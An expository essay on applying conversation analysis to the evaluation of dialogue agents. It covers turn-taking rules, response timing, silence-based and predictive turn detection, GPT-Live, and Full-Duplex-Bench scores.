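# Conversation analysis as a way to evaluate chatbots, voice agents and social robots

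## What conversation analysis is and what ordinary evaluations leave out

Conversation analysis (CA) is a branch of sociology that studies how people organise social interaction. Conversation analysts record talk that would have taken place anyway, such as talk on the telephone, at the dinner table or in a doctor's surgery. They transcribe the recordings in detail, including breaths and timings to a tenth of a second, and then try to work out how the speakers knew when to start, hinted at a request without quite making it, or noticed and cleared up a misunderstanding. For decades they studied almost entirely conversations between people. Many people now also talk to dialogue agents, a term that covers text chatbots, voice agents and talking robots, and the builders of these systems want to know how well they converse. The usual tests don't measure what conversation analysts study, which raises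 the question of whether CA could improve on them.

### A science of recorded talk

Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson developed CA in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Sacks had worked since the early 1960s with the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who founded ethnomethodology, the study of the methods people use to make their conduct understandable to each other. Garfinkel wanted to identify the things everyone does without remarking on them. One of his methods was to disrupt a routine and watch how people restored sense to it. Sacks and his colleagues pursued the same question by studying recordings of ordinary talk, which they could replay as often as they liked.

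Conversation analysts had good reason to insist on recordings. People converse fluently but are bad at describing how they do it, and even trained observers make mistakes when they can hear a conversation only once. Schegloff, in *Interaction*, recalls an anthropologist who reported in 1974 that the members of one community talked "contrapuntally", in effect without taking turns. A later researcher examined video from the same area and found turn-taking virtually identical to the kind Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson had described.

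Jefferson devised the notation that most conversation analysts still use. An invented exchange between a couple gives an idea of it:

```
1  Ros:  Are you using the car tonight?
2        (0.8)
3  Tom:  .hh We:ll I've got [choir at seven,
4  Ros:                     [No that's fi:ne.
5  Tom:  You cou- (.) you could drop me off though.
```

A number in round brackets gives the length of a silence in seconds, and a dot in round brackets marks a silence too short to time. A colon marks a stretched sound, a hyphen marks a word broken off, and ".hh" marks an audible in-breath. Square brackets, one above the other, mark the point where two people begin to talk at once. Full stops, question marks and commas show pitch rather than grammar. The voice falls at a full stop, rises at a question mark, and rises slightly at a comma, as if the speaker is going to continue.

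Rewritten as ordinary prose, this exchange would be a question about the car, an answer about choir practice and an offer. That version would leave out the most interesting detail, that Ros gives way in line 4 before Tom has stated his reason. Eight tenths of a second of silence, a breath and a drawn-out "well" were enough for her to tell that a refusal was coming.

Lines 1 and 3 form an adjacency pair, meaning two actions by different speakers in which the first makes the second expected. The most common kind is a question and its answer, and another is an invitation and its acceptance or refusal. Despite the name, the two actions need not be next to each other. In one of Schegloff's recordings, a speaker asks whether last night was the first time the other had met "Missiz Kelly". The other replies "Met whom?", the first speaker repeats the name, and only then does the other answer "Yes".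 The inserted pair delays the answer to the original question but doesn't remove the need for one. An evaluator who judged each reply against the previous turn might well fault "Met whom?" for not answering the question, although it was the quickest way to a true answer.

Nobody in the invented exchange asks to borrow the car, so an analyst who says that Ros was leading up to that request needs evidence. Tom's reply provides it. "Yes" would have been a complete answer to a question about his plans, but he mentions an engagement, which matters only if she wants the car. Ros could have said that she was merely curious, but she accepts his reading by saying "that's fine". This method is called the next-turn proof procedure. Each reply shows how its speaker understood the previous turn, and the analyst relies on that rather than guessing at intentions. According to *Machine Down* (Eisenmann,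 Mlynář and colleagues, 2023), Sacks also held that a next turn can change what the earlier one meant. For instance, Tom's offer in line 5 turns his choir practice into an obstacle that they can get round.

This is weaker than proof, because people let misunderstandings pass, and a listener may nod along to something he didn't understand. The analyst recovers the understanding that one party displayed and the other didn't challenge. Either may have privately thought something different, but both went on to act on that understanding.

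Schegloff treats talk as the solution to a handful of problems that arise wherever people converse, and calls the practices that solve them generic. He sets out five such orders:

- Turn-taking is how people settle who speaks next and when.
- Sequence organisation is how successive turns hang together as a course of action, most often by way of adjacency pairs.
- Repair is how speakers deal with problems of speaking, hearing or understanding.
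- Word selection is the choice of one accurate description over others that are just as accurate.
- Overall structural organisation is how people open and close an occasion of talk and find the right place in it for what they have to do, so that a request in the first few seconds sounds urgent.

All of them involve action, which means building a turn so that the other person can recognise it as, for example, a complaint or an invitation.

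Word selection is perhaps the least familiar of these, and it bears directly on how one might judge a machine. In a telephone call that Schegloff analyses, a student tells a friend that she came across a play while looking in the Calendar section of the newspaper "the week before my birthday". She could have given the date instead, and a fact-checker would have accepted either version, but her wording lets the friend gather that she had been looking for something to do on her birthday without her saying so.

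### How researchers usually evaluate dialogue agents

*Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest picture of ordinary evaluation practice. It reviews 122 studies of text chatbots that help people complete tasks, mainly in customer service, selected from nearly 3,500 records collected in December 2021. It sorts the studies' measures into two groups. Intrinsic measures concern the system itself: whether it classifies the user's request correctly, how good its sentences are and how efficiently it runs. The other measures concern the system in use, and include task success, usability and the user's experience.

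Within each family, the reviewers found that researchers use different names for the same quality or the same name for different qualities, and often fail to report clearly how they turned an idea such as "coherence" into a measure. Braggaar and colleagues also note how hard it is to define a good dialogue. In practice, researchers tend to define it at one of three levels.

The lowest level of evaluation is the single reply. Software compares the reply with a model answer, or a paid rater reads it and judges its quality. *Measure only what is measurable* (van Miltenburg, Braggaar and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists in language technology prefer automatic scores because human raters are slow and expensive, and that when they do use raters, they typically ask a single question about each quality. Some specialists test the system on simulated fragments of conversation, without a user.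 The paper describes two tests of assistants that guide a cook through a recipe. One team used conversations in which crowd workers played the parts, and another used exchanges that had involved no cooking. A conversation analyst would object that people who are cooking talk differently from people who are pretending to cook.

Other evaluations ask people to rate a whole conversation for fluency, satisfaction, or how human the other party seemed. This is closer to how communication researchers work. They rely mainly on interviews and on experiments followed by questionnaires. They ask whether customers were satisfied, whether they would use the chatbot again and what they now think of the company. Van Miltenburg and colleagues observe that few of these researchers have gone through the complete logs of the conversations they ask about.

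Experiments that Garfinkel ran in the late 1950s, described by Eisenmann and colleagues, give a reason to be wary of such ratings. Participants used a microphone to ask a counsellor about serious personal problems. The counsellor could answer only yes or no, and the answers were random, but participants treated them as answers to their questions. When a reply made no obvious sense, they asked another question to find out what the counsellor had in mind. Many came away satisfied, often more so with the random answers. Garfinkel was studying how people make sense of things, not rating scales, so we can't use his work to estimate how inflated modern scores are. But it is clear enough that the error would be upward, because people who have worked hard to make a conversation meaningful may give the other party credit for the result.

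Task success, the third level, looks more solid, since the customer has either changed the booking or not. For many commercial systems it is the most important figure. But it is a single result for a long series of turns, so a designer can learn very little from it about where the conversation went wrong.

Ordinary evaluations can miss a plain failure. In *Some Conversational Challenges of Talking with Machines*, Reeves transcribed some of his own exchanges with an Amazon Echo smart speaker. In one, he and a companion were trying out what it could do. After a question about the weather in Denver, the device forecast snow, with a high of minus ten degrees. The companion then asked, "what about next week". After 1.8 seconds of silence, the device began giving the coming week's weather for Nottingham, the English city where Reeves works, instead of Denver.

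If both forecasts were accurate, each reply is correct and well formed. The second even suits the question just before it, because someone who asks about next week without any context probably wants the local weather. A log of completed requests would include both, but the user still doesn't know what the weather in Denver will be next week. The problem is in the connection between the turns. "What about" links the new question to the previous one, and the reply ignores that link.

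The recording contains evidence of failure that none of the usual measures capture. The companion said "ah" with falling intonation before the device had finished its sentence. Reeves interprets this as a response to the unexplained switch of city. This interpretation applies the next-turn proof procedure to a machine, and requires neither a model answer nor a questionnaire.

A careful rater who saw the whole exchange would probably have caught the mistake too, and current language models, which are far more capable than the Echo of 2017, would seldom lose track of Denver. But better models don't make scoring replies one by one more reliable. If anything, these scores become less informative as individual replies become more polished.

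Another of Reeves's transcripts shows the limits of task success as a measure. He was entering a workshop in his calendar, and the device proposed five in the afternoon. He corrected it by saying "nine to five pm", meaning the working day. The device then offered 4:51 pm, which is nine minutes to five. "No," he said, "nine am", and as he was adding "to five" the device cancelled the entry. A measure of task success would correctly record this as a failure, but it would not record that the trouble began with an ambiguous phrase, or that the device treated "no" as a command to cancel while Reeves was still correcting it.

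Van Miltenburg and colleagues would like measures of conversation to come with "conversation requirements", much as software comes with system requirements. These would state the least that a conversation must contain before anyone can judge a given quality from it. They propose to describe how rich an exchange is by such things as its length, its genre, and whether the user types, speaks or presses buttons. Judging fluency takes little material, but judging the user's mood may take a great deal, and where there is too little they recommend going back to questionnaires. Such requirements are sensible and apply to conversation analysis too, since a user who can only press buttons hardly produces a next turn worth inspecting. However, Van Miltenburg and colleagues hope to infer from a conversation log how users feel and what they think of the company. A conversation analyst would try only to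 establish what the user took the last reply to be doing, which is a smaller claim that the log can often support.

### From the photocopier to the chatbot

The founders of the field took an early interest in talking machines. In 1966 Garfinkel and Sacks wrote a proposal for US Air Force research funding. Eisenmann and colleagues found in the archives that it discussed attempts to program computers to "converse". Garfinkel wrote that all such attempts seemed to share one criterion of success, that the user should find the exchange reasonable or credible. He wanted to know what methods users relied on to decide this. In 1967 and 1968 he worked at Harvard with ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning them into questions, and in 1969 with a similar program named LYRIC. He wrote scripts for these programs that he could disrupt, and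 counted it a good result when the machine reported that it was down. He concluded that ELIZA felt human to many users because they supplied the competence it lacked. Nearly all of this work stayed unpublished, so it had little chance to influence later research.

The study that did shape the field was Lucy Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), which investigated a large, complicated photocopier at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. The copier had a computer-based "expert help system" meant to instruct people in its use. The name came from the expert systems of the day, whose designers, as Suchman explains in *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2006), took expertise to consist of propositions about a domain and rules for applying them. The copier's system was also designed on the assumption that what people do reflects a plan in their heads, so that a machine can make sense of their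 actions by identifying the plan.

The 1987 book that grew out of the report, also titled *Plans and Situated Actions*, made the work widely known. Suchman filmed people using the system for the first time. The copier inferred the user's plan from the actions it could detect, then interpreted later actions according to that plan. It could not detect other cues, such as a puzzled look or a remark to a colleague. Its instructions could therefore be correct for the job it had inferred but useless to the person using it, as in the more recent Denver problem.

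Suchman concluded that the machine's insensitivity to particular circumstances was "a central design resource, and a fundamental limitation". Designers could build the machine only because they had settled in advance what each action would count as. She argued that people do make plans, but the plans are necessarily vague, and people get through an actual encounter by responding to what happens and by noticing and repairing differences of understanding as they go. On this view, the parties keep producing shared understanding together, so a designer cannot put it into the machine beforehand.

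*AI in situated action* (Mlynář, de Rijk and colleagues, 2024) reviews 53 studies, published between 1994 and 2022, in which conversation analysts or ethnomethodologists examined recordings of people dealing with some form of AI. Of these, 27 concern robots, 13 voice interfaces, nine on-screen characters and two automated vehicles. Only two concern chatbots, which the reviewers find surprising because the technology is several decades old.

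Miscommunication is the main subject of 14 of the studies, and gaze, gesture and displays of emotion are the main subject of another 14. Six deal mainly with how encounters open and close. People taking leave of a robot often say something like "I have to go", as they would to a person, but then leave no room for a reply, or simply walk off. In one case that Mlynář and colleagues cite, a woman lived with a robot rabbit for ten days and left more and more often without any closing. How she left is evidence of whether she still regarded the rabbit as somebody to talk to, which she was not asked in any questionnaire. That evidence comes from one person and a small number of partings.

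The review also covers Lenny, a telephone system that people use to answer unwanted callers. Lenny plays only pre-recorded lines, in which the speaker hesitates and has trouble hearing, and the calls last just under ten minutes on average. Lenny does very well on conversation length, which is easy to measure. Callers stay on the line because they hope to sell something, and because a person who seems willing but hard of hearing gives them a reason to try again.

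Conversation analysts prize natural recordings, but only 11 of the 53 studies reviewed by Mlynář and colleagues used encounters that would have happened without the researchers. In 23, the researchers arranged the encounter outside a laboratory, for example by placing a robot in a museum or by recruiting the users, and 20 used laboratory experiments (one study appears in both groups). In 11 studies, a hidden human operator controlled the system for at least part of the work. The findings on how people treat a machine may still hold reasonably well, but it is harder to know how often any given trouble arises in everyday use. The last search for the review was on 21 December 2022, just as chatbots built on large language models were reaching a mass public, so it offers very little evidence about them. Many conversation analysts have since studied these chatbots. *Conversation analysis for artificial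 intelligence* (Waring and Lee, 2026) collects new studies and discusses the methodological difficulties of applying CA to such conversations.

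## How people and voice agents decide when to speak

When two people talk on the telephone, each usually starts within a fraction of a second of the other finishing, even though they can't see each other, haven't agreed on an order of speaking and don't know how long the other will talk. Voice agents have been much worse at this, mainly because most of them wait for silence before they do anything. People usually listen for where a turn is heading and get ready to speak while the other person is still talking.

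### The rules for taking a turn

*A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, 1974) gives the standard account of turn-taking. It starts from facts that anyone can check against a recording. Usually one person talks at a time. Overlaps are common but brief, and most changes of speaker involve little or no gap. Speakers have to settle who talks, in what order and for how long one turn at a time, whereas the rules of a debate fix these in advance.

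A speaker builds a turn out of turn-constructional units (TCUs). A TCU is a word, phrase, clause or sentence that can be a complete turn by itself, such as "Huh?" or "On Mondays?". Before a unit ends, listeners can tell roughly what is needed to finish it, which Sacks and colleagues called projection. For example, someone who hears "Could you pick up the" knows that at least a noun is coming. The point where a unit could be complete is a transition-relevance place (TRP), and another speaker may start there. Anyone who gets a turn is entitled at first to one TCU.

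At the first TRP, these rules apply in order:

- **Rule 1a.** If the current speaker has selected someone to go next, for example by asking that person a question, the person selected has the right and the duty to speak. Nobody else has either.
- **Rule 1b.** If the current speaker has selected nobody, anyone else may start, and the first to start gets the turn.
- **Rule 1c.** If nobody else starts, the current speaker may continue.
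- **Rule 2.** If the current speaker does continue, rules 1a to 1c apply again at the next TRP, and so on until someone else takes over.

The order of these rules puts everyone under time pressure. A speaker who wants to choose the next speaker must do it before the first TRP, because after that anyone may start speaking. A listener who wants the turn must start right at the TRP, before another listener does or the speaker continues.

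The same pressure makes overlaps common. In one recording, a man can't think what people call the dogs that pull sleighs. Someone says "Huskies", and two others repeat the word at the same moment because each aimed for the earliest possible start. Overlap also occurs when a speaker adds something after the turn could have ended. A man who is asked "What's yer name again please sir" can begin his answer during the polite ending because the question was complete without it. Such overlaps are short because they begin where the current speaker was about to stop.

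Grammar alone doesn't mark a TRP. In *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, Levinson and Torreira (2015) discuss a woman who begins a story with "Vera was talking on the phone to her mom". The sentence could have ended after "talking" or "phone", but her listener stays silent at both points. When her pitch rises at the end, he says only "mm hm", because a story has clearly begun and isn't over. He uses her words, her pitch and the action under way to work out that he can respond briefly but shouldn't take a full turn yet.

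A voice agent that talks to one person at a time doesn't have to work out who speaks next, but it still has to recognise TRPs. It also has to allow for the possibility that a user who falls silent at a TRP is about to continue, as rule 1c permits.

### A fifth of a second

In *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, Stivers, Enfield and colleagues (2009) filmed informal conversations in ten languages, some spoken by small indigenous communities and some by many millions of people, and measured how long people took to answer yes/no questions. Speakers of all ten languages avoided overlap and kept silences short, although anthropologists had reported large cultural differences in the pace of talk. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* gives the study's average gap as 208 milliseconds (ms), with averages for individual languages ranging from 7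 ms in Japanese to 469 ms in Danish. In all the languages, people took longer to disconfirm than to confirm, and they answered sooner if the questioner was looking at them.

*The intersection of turn-taking and repair* cites a comparison in Dutch that found no significant difference in timing between answers to questions and a random sample of other turns. This is some evidence that answers to yes/no questions are not unusually quick. The average response time is less certain. A later study of 24 languages, cited in *Human turn-taking development*, put it at only 59 ms. *Expanded transition spaces* reports that speakers of Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, took 750 ms on average to answer the 62 questions that one researcher timed, but it advises caution in comparing this figure with the others because the methods differed. People everywhere seem to keep gaps short by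 their own standards, but there is no single human response time for a machine to copy.

Levinson and Torreira noticed that a 200 ms gap between turns is surprisingly short. Experiments on speech production show that people need about 600 ms to prepare a single new word, so someone who answers after 200 ms must have begun preparing at least 400 ms before the other person stopped.

Most responses begin too soon to be reactions to the speaker's silence. Levinson and Torreira work out how long such a reaction would take. Consonants such as "p", "t" and "k" contain a silence of up to 180 ms, so a listener needs about 200 ms to be sure that the speaker has stopped. The fastest possible vocal reaction, uttering a vowel prepared beforehand, takes another 200 ms, or 350 ms if the listener has to choose between two prepared responses. A listener who waited for silence and then made even this simple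 choice would begin after about 550 ms, whereas between 70 and 82 per cent of responses begin within 500 ms.

Critics of the 1974 model doubted that speakers aim for a clean handover. They found that under one per cent of speaker changes had practically no gap, meaning less than 10 ms, and that about 40 per cent involved some overlap. They also pointed out that 41 to 45 per cent of the intervals between speakers exceed 200 ms, which they thought long enough for a reaction to silence. Levinson and Torreira answer that people don't perceive a gap or an overlap of less than about 120 ms, and that overlaps take up less than five per cent of all the talk. These figures rule out reacting to silence as the usual method, but they leave open how much listeners rely on the sound of a speaker's last syllable. Levinson and Torreira agree that this sound matters, and cite an experiment in which Dutch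 listeners used it to recognise the end of a question.

Listeners can start preparing a reply early because they often know what sort of reply is needed long before they know the exact words of the question. *Timing in Conversation* gives the example of a café customer who hears "What can" from the person behind the counter. The customer can start preparing an order then, and needs the rest of the sentence mainly to know when to start speaking.

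### What a delay tells the listener

Answers normally come so fast that people notice a late one. Levinson and Torreira quote a telephone caller who asks whether the other person will be in the office on Monday, "by any chance". After two seconds of silence, the caller answers his own question with "Probably not." Ros reached the same conclusion after a much shorter silence in the exchange about the car.

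When the gap before a reply exceeds roughly 300 ms, an unqualified acceptance becomes less likely, and both acceptances and refusals are more likely to take the form people use for bad news, as in "Yes, but". Gaps of about 700 ms or more are associated with refusals and other unwelcome responses. In experiments, people begin to infer that something is wrong once the gap reaches about 600 ms.

The length of a gap doesn't by itself determine what it means. Someone may answer late because the question was hard, and among Garrwa speakers 750 ms is an ordinary gap. The meaning also depends on where the silence falls. After a question, rule 1a makes the person asked responsible for the silence, so it counts as their hesitation. After a remark that didn't select a next speaker, the same silence may mean only that the topic has run out.

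Delays can mislead both voice agents and their users. Suppose an agent asks "Shall I book the six o'clock flight?" and the user says nothing for a second. A person who had asked that question would suspect that six o'clock was too early and might offer another flight. An agent that treats silence only as missing input will ask again or, worse, book the flight. An agent that takes a second to agree to a simple request may also sound reluctant when it was only processing. However, the evidence on delay comes from conversations between people, and users may learn to discount a machine's slowness.

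### Waiting for silence

The simplest way to make an agent take turns is to give it a timer. A small program called a voice activity detector continuously classifies incoming sound as speech or something else. When it has detected no speech for a set period, the agent treats the user's turn as finished. In a talk published by AI Engineer in 2025, the speaker said that most commercial voice agents worked roughly this way, with a period of about half a second.

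Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, describe the trouble this caused at OpenAI, where they are engineers. The detector cut the user off when it triggered too soon and made the reply feel sluggish when it triggered too late. The language model could not start work until the detector had triggered.

An invented example shows why no timer setting avoids both faults. A patient telephones a clinic's voice agent and pauses 20 times in the middle of what she is saying. Ten pauses last less than 0.3 seconds, five between 0.3 and 0.5 seconds, and three between 0.5 and 0.8 seconds. One lasts 1 second, and another lasts 1.5 seconds while she looks for her diary. After the timer runs out, the agent takes another 0.4 seconds to start speaking, and it speaks even if she has started talking again.

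| Silence threshold | Pauses mistaken for the end of a turn | Delay before every reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 10 | 0.7 s |
| 0.5 s | 5 | 0.9 s |
| 0.8 s | 2 | 1.2 s |
| 1.2 s | 1 | 1.6 s |
| 1.6 s | 0 | 2.0 s |

With the common half-second setting, the agent wrongly takes the turn five times and still answers later than people usually do when they have good news. The only setting in the table that never cuts her off makes every reply two seconds late, and the caller in Levinson and Torreira's example gave up hope after that long. A faster language model would not solve this. Even if the extra 0.4 seconds fell to zero, the agent would need a threshold of 0.2 seconds to match the human gap, and it would then treat at least half of her pauses as the end of her turn.

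The durations are made up, but the conflict is real. Levinson and Torreira cite measurements from a large body of recordings in which silences between two stretches of talk by the *same* speaker were, on average, about 140 ms longer than gaps between different speakers. The 1974 rules predict this, because a speaker may go on only after others have had a chance to come in. Between people, then, a longer silence is if anything more typical of a speaker who will continue, whereas an agent that relies on a timer treats it as a sign that the speaker has finished.

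The words often show whether a speaker has finished, which a silence timer can't detect. "I'd like to move my appointment to" isn't a complete turn, however long the silence after it.

### Predicting the end of a turn

Some researchers have therefore trained models to predict changes of speaker. Ekstedt and Skantze introduced one of these, TurnGPT, in 2020. Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *Understanding predictive models of turn-taking in spoken interaction* explains that TurnGPT has the same architecture as the GPT language models, but its developers trained it further on conversation transcripts with a special marker at each change of speaker. After each word, it estimates how likely the marker is to come next. Voice activity projection, a method from the same two researchers, uses sound instead. It predicts which of the two parties will be talking over the next moments, which lets a program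 tell whether the current speaker is likely to keep the turn or give it up. With either method, an agent can start preparing before any silence begins.

Both methods learn from what speakers actually did, but under the 1974 rules listeners may let a TRP pass, and they often do. The recording then shows one person talking without a break, and a model that learns from changes of speaker will wrongly treat the TRP as a place where nobody else could have come in.

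In 2024, Muhammad Umair, Vasanth Sarathy and JP de Ruiter of Tufts University found a way to identify these missed opportunities. They recorded 118 people listening to 55 turns, each by a single speaker. The listeners had to say something brief, such as "hmm" or "yes", whenever they sensed an opportunity to speak. When a large language model was given transcripts and asked to find the same places, it did far worse than the listeners.

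At the time, the researchers blamed the training data. Language models had learned mostly from written text, which is structured differently from talk, and further training on a small amount of conversation brought only limited improvement. In Tufts Now's *Researchers discover why AI does a poor job*, Sarathy suggests that, more fundamentally, the models may not understand the content well enough. De Ruiter adds that listeners rely mainly on content. People still find most TRPs when experimenters flatten the pitch to a monotone and leave the words intact, but they can no longer find them when experimenters muffle the speech so that only its melody and rhythm come through.

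In September 2026, two of the three researchers returned to the same listeners' responses with a different method in *Using Semantic Uncertainty to Estimate Transition Relevance in Turn-taking* (Umair and de Ruiter, 2026). They had the model continue the turn many times and measured how much the continuations differed in meaning, instead of asking it where the TRPs were, as they had before.

In the invented sentence "We went to Rome for our honeymoon", most continuations after "our" will mention a holiday, a honeymoon or an anniversary. After "honeymoon", the speaker might go on to talk about the food, the weather or married life. The range of likely meanings suddenly widens at this point, and a listener could well start speaking.

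The procedure has two stages. After every word, a language model writes 25 possible continuations of the turn so far. A second model converts each continuation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that a program can calculate how similar any two of them are. The program combines the similarities into one uncertainty score:

```
U = −(1/K) · Σᵤ log( Σᵥ exp( S(u,v) / τ ) )
```

Here K is the number of continuations, S(u,v) is the similarity between continuations u and v, and τ controls how much weight the closest matches receive. The more alike the continuations are, the lower U is. In the second stage, the program smooths the word-by-word series of U values, compares the latest change with recent ones, and marks a TRP if the change is unusually large in either direction. A sudden drop counts because the listener may then be able to foresee the rest. Like a listener, the program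 uses only the words up to that point.

The responses yielded 842 TRPs among 5,195 possible positions. Umair and de Ruiter scored each method by F0.5, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of marked places that were TRPs with the share of TRPs that the method marked. It gives more weight to the first, because a false alarm makes an agent interrupt. A program that marked a TRP after every word would score about 0.19. Asking language models directly for the TRPs scored 0.22 at best, and training a model on the listeners' responses scored 0.27 at best. The new method averaged 0.545 over 2,304 combinations of settings, and even its worst combination scored 0.385, higher than every alternative.

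Some of the improvement might have come from the rule for spotting unusual changes. To check, Umair and de Ruiter applied the same rule to two simpler measures that ignored meaning and tracked only how unsure the model was about the next words. These averaged 0.32 and 0.33, so the differences in meaning did contribute to the improvement.

This result weakens the deeper explanation from 2024. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, failed when the researchers asked it directly for TRPs, but the continuations it generated contained much of the information needed to find them. The failure was therefore at least partly due to how the researchers asked. All the models in the new comparison are also old by the standards of late 2026, so current models may score higher when asked directly.

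A score of 0.545 is still far from agreement with listeners. The data cover only English turns by single speakers, and the method ignores pitch, gaze and everything else that isn't in the transcript. Generating continuations after every word also takes a lot of computation, although two continuations worked almost as well as 25. Nobody has yet shown that the method runs fast enough for a live conversation.

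### From fast replies to continuous listening

Commercial developers concentrated first on speed. ChatGPT's original voice mode passed the user's speech through three models in turn, one to transcribe it, one to write a reply and one to read the reply aloud. On average this took 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. In May 2024 OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a single model that takes in and produces sound directly. According to OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), the model responded to speech in 320 ms on average and 232 ms at its fastest. The announcement described this as "similar to human response time" and linked to the ten-language study by Stivers and colleagues.

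Federico Rossano, a co-author of that study, replied on LinkedIn that he was honoured by the link, but he objected that OpenAI had treated the average gap as "a benchmark to hit" rather than "a signal to interpret". He wrote that delays and overlapping talk both mean something.

The study's findings support him. Its average combines quick confirmations with slower disconfirmations, and the difference helps a listener to see a "no" coming. An agent that accepts and declines with the same delay could match the human average and still give no such warning. OpenAI did have good reason to want speed, because users can't learn anything from a delay when every reply takes five seconds. Faster replies make it possible to vary the timing in ways that inform users, but developers still have to design that variation.

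GPT-4o had not solved the problem of when to start speaking either. According to Uberti and Malkani, voice systems of this second type still depended on a turn detector. OpenAI acknowledges in *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) that a brief pause or background noise could make the system interrupt.

GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, has no turn detector between the user and the model. It is a full-duplex model, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. Many times a second, it decides whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. It can say "mhmm" while the user is talking and stay quiet while the user thinks. This is much closer to the 1974 model than a timer is, because the system can take each opportunity to speak or let it pass. But OpenAI's descriptions list the model's options without explaining how it chooses among them. A full-duplex design also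 doesn't guarantee good timing. *Talking Turns* (2025) reports that Moshi, an earlier full-duplex model, interrupted too aggressively and mostly kept talking when users interrupted it.

OpenAI's GPT-Live handles the conversation itself and passes questions that need a search or long reasoning to a more capable model, which at launch was GPT-5.5. The system opens a session with that model at the start of the call and gives it the conversation so far, so that it is ready when needed. Audio travels by a separate route, so a slow search can't delay it. In the meantime, GPT-Live can say something like "let me check that". People do the same when they need time. The phrase explains the wait, so the other person is less likely to take the silence as reluctance.

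Such phrases also make a system look faster than it is if the delay is measured only to the first sound. Agora, which sells live-audio technology, timed GPT-Live this way in July 2026. The typical delay was more than a second, almost the same as in the previous voice mode, but it varied far less between replies. Users therefore no longer face random, meaningless delays. When people talk to each other, though, their timing varies with what they are about to say, and a steady delay can't convey that.

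In September OpenAI made the model available to other companies. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports better benchmark scores and an early evaluation by Speak, which offers a language tutor. The tutor interrupted learners almost 80 per cent less often than with earlier turn-based systems. This is a demanding use, because language learners often pause in mid-sentence. But the tutor also gave them more time before it responded, and as the example of the clinic shows, even a crude timer interrupts less if it waits longer. To judge how much better the new model recognises the end of a turn, one would also need to know how long it took to respond when learners had finished.

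GPT-Live works without fixed turns, but much of the software around it still needs them, including the transcript on the user's screen and some of OpenAI's safety systems. Uberti and Malkani explain that a server reconstructs the turns from partial transcripts and timing, and keeps the latest message provisional until one party has clearly held the floor for a while. A short "mm hmm" from the model during the user's turn may not appear as a separate message, and if the user speaks in the middle of a reply, the server still tries to display the reply as a coherent whole. This makes the transcript easier to read but removes overlaps and hides where the two parties disrupted each other, so anyone studying the timing of these conversations will need the audio.

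## Tests of turn-taking in voice models

In most tests of turn-taking, software plays recorded or synthetic user speech to a voice model, records what the model says, and checks when it started and stopped speaking. Researchers can then compare many models on the same material. But they first have to decide what the model should do at each point, and a conversation analyst would dispute some of their decisions.

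### Full-Duplex-Bench

Guan-Ting Lin and colleagues released Full-Duplex-Bench in 2025 and have extended it several times since. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM Is All You Need*, describe version 1.0, which uses 727 clips to test four behaviours:

- Pause handling (353 clips): the user pauses in the middle of a turn, and the model should not take the turn.
- Backchannels (55 clips): the user talks at length, and the model should give short signals such as "mm-hm" without taking over.
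- Smooth turn-taking (119 clips): the user finishes, and the model should reply.
- User interruption (200 clips): the user cuts in, and the model should respond to what the user now wants.

The main measure is the turn-over rate. Soltani and Boulianne (2026), who built a French version of the benchmark, explain in *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue* that silence or a backchannel scores 0, any other response scores 1, and the rate is the average of these scores. A low rate is good in tests of pause handling and backchannels, and a high rate is good in tests of smooth turn-taking and interruptions.

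Here is an invented sample of eight clips from the clinic's voice agent:

| The user | The agent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| pauses after "I'd like to move my appointment to" | stays silent | 0 |
| pauses after "because my son" | "Mm-hm." | 0 |
| pauses after "It's on" | "Which day would suit you?" | 1 |
| pauses after "so I was wondering" | stays silent | 0 |
| finishes: "Is Thursday free?" | "Yes, at ten." | 1 |
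| finishes: "My name's Ada Brown." | "Mm-hm." | 0 |
| finishes: "Could you text me the time?" | "Of course." | 1 |
| finishes: "What should I bring?" | stays silent | 0 |

The turn-over rate is 1/4, or 0.25, for pause handling and 2/4, or 0.5, for smooth turn-taking. Averaging all eight clips would be meaningless, because a 1 is a mistake in the top half of the table and a success in the bottom half. An agent that never spoke would score 0 on both tests, which is the best possible score for pause handling and the worst for smooth turn-taking. The "mm-hm" after Ada Brown's name also counts as a failure to take the turn, although a human receptionist might well say that while typing.

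For backchannels, there are two further measures. One is how often the model produces them. The other compares when they occur in each clip with when people produced them, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

```
JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P·log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q·log₂(Q/M),   where M = (P + Q)/2
```

P is the human distribution over the clip and Q is the model's. The divergence is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. If people place half their backchannels in each half of a clip and the model places all of its own in the second half, the divergence is about 0.31.

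The table shows some published results that Chen and colleagues reproduce, next to the scores that Soltani and Boulianne obtained for people in French telephone calls. PersonaPlex is a version of Moshi that developers can give a role and a voice. GPT-Realtime is OpenAI's older voice model for developers, and Gemini Live is Google's. The pause column covers only clips of real speech.

| | Took the turn in a pause | Took the turn at its end | Delay (s) | Backchannels per minute | Divergence from human timing |
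|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.47 | 0.4 | 0.98 |
| Gemini Live 2.0 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 1.30 | 0.7 | 0.90 |
| PersonaPlex | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 1.5 | 0.65 |
| Moshi | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.1 | 0.96 |
| Chen and colleagues' model | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 4.4 | 0.75 |
| People (French calls) | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 6.8 | 0.59 |

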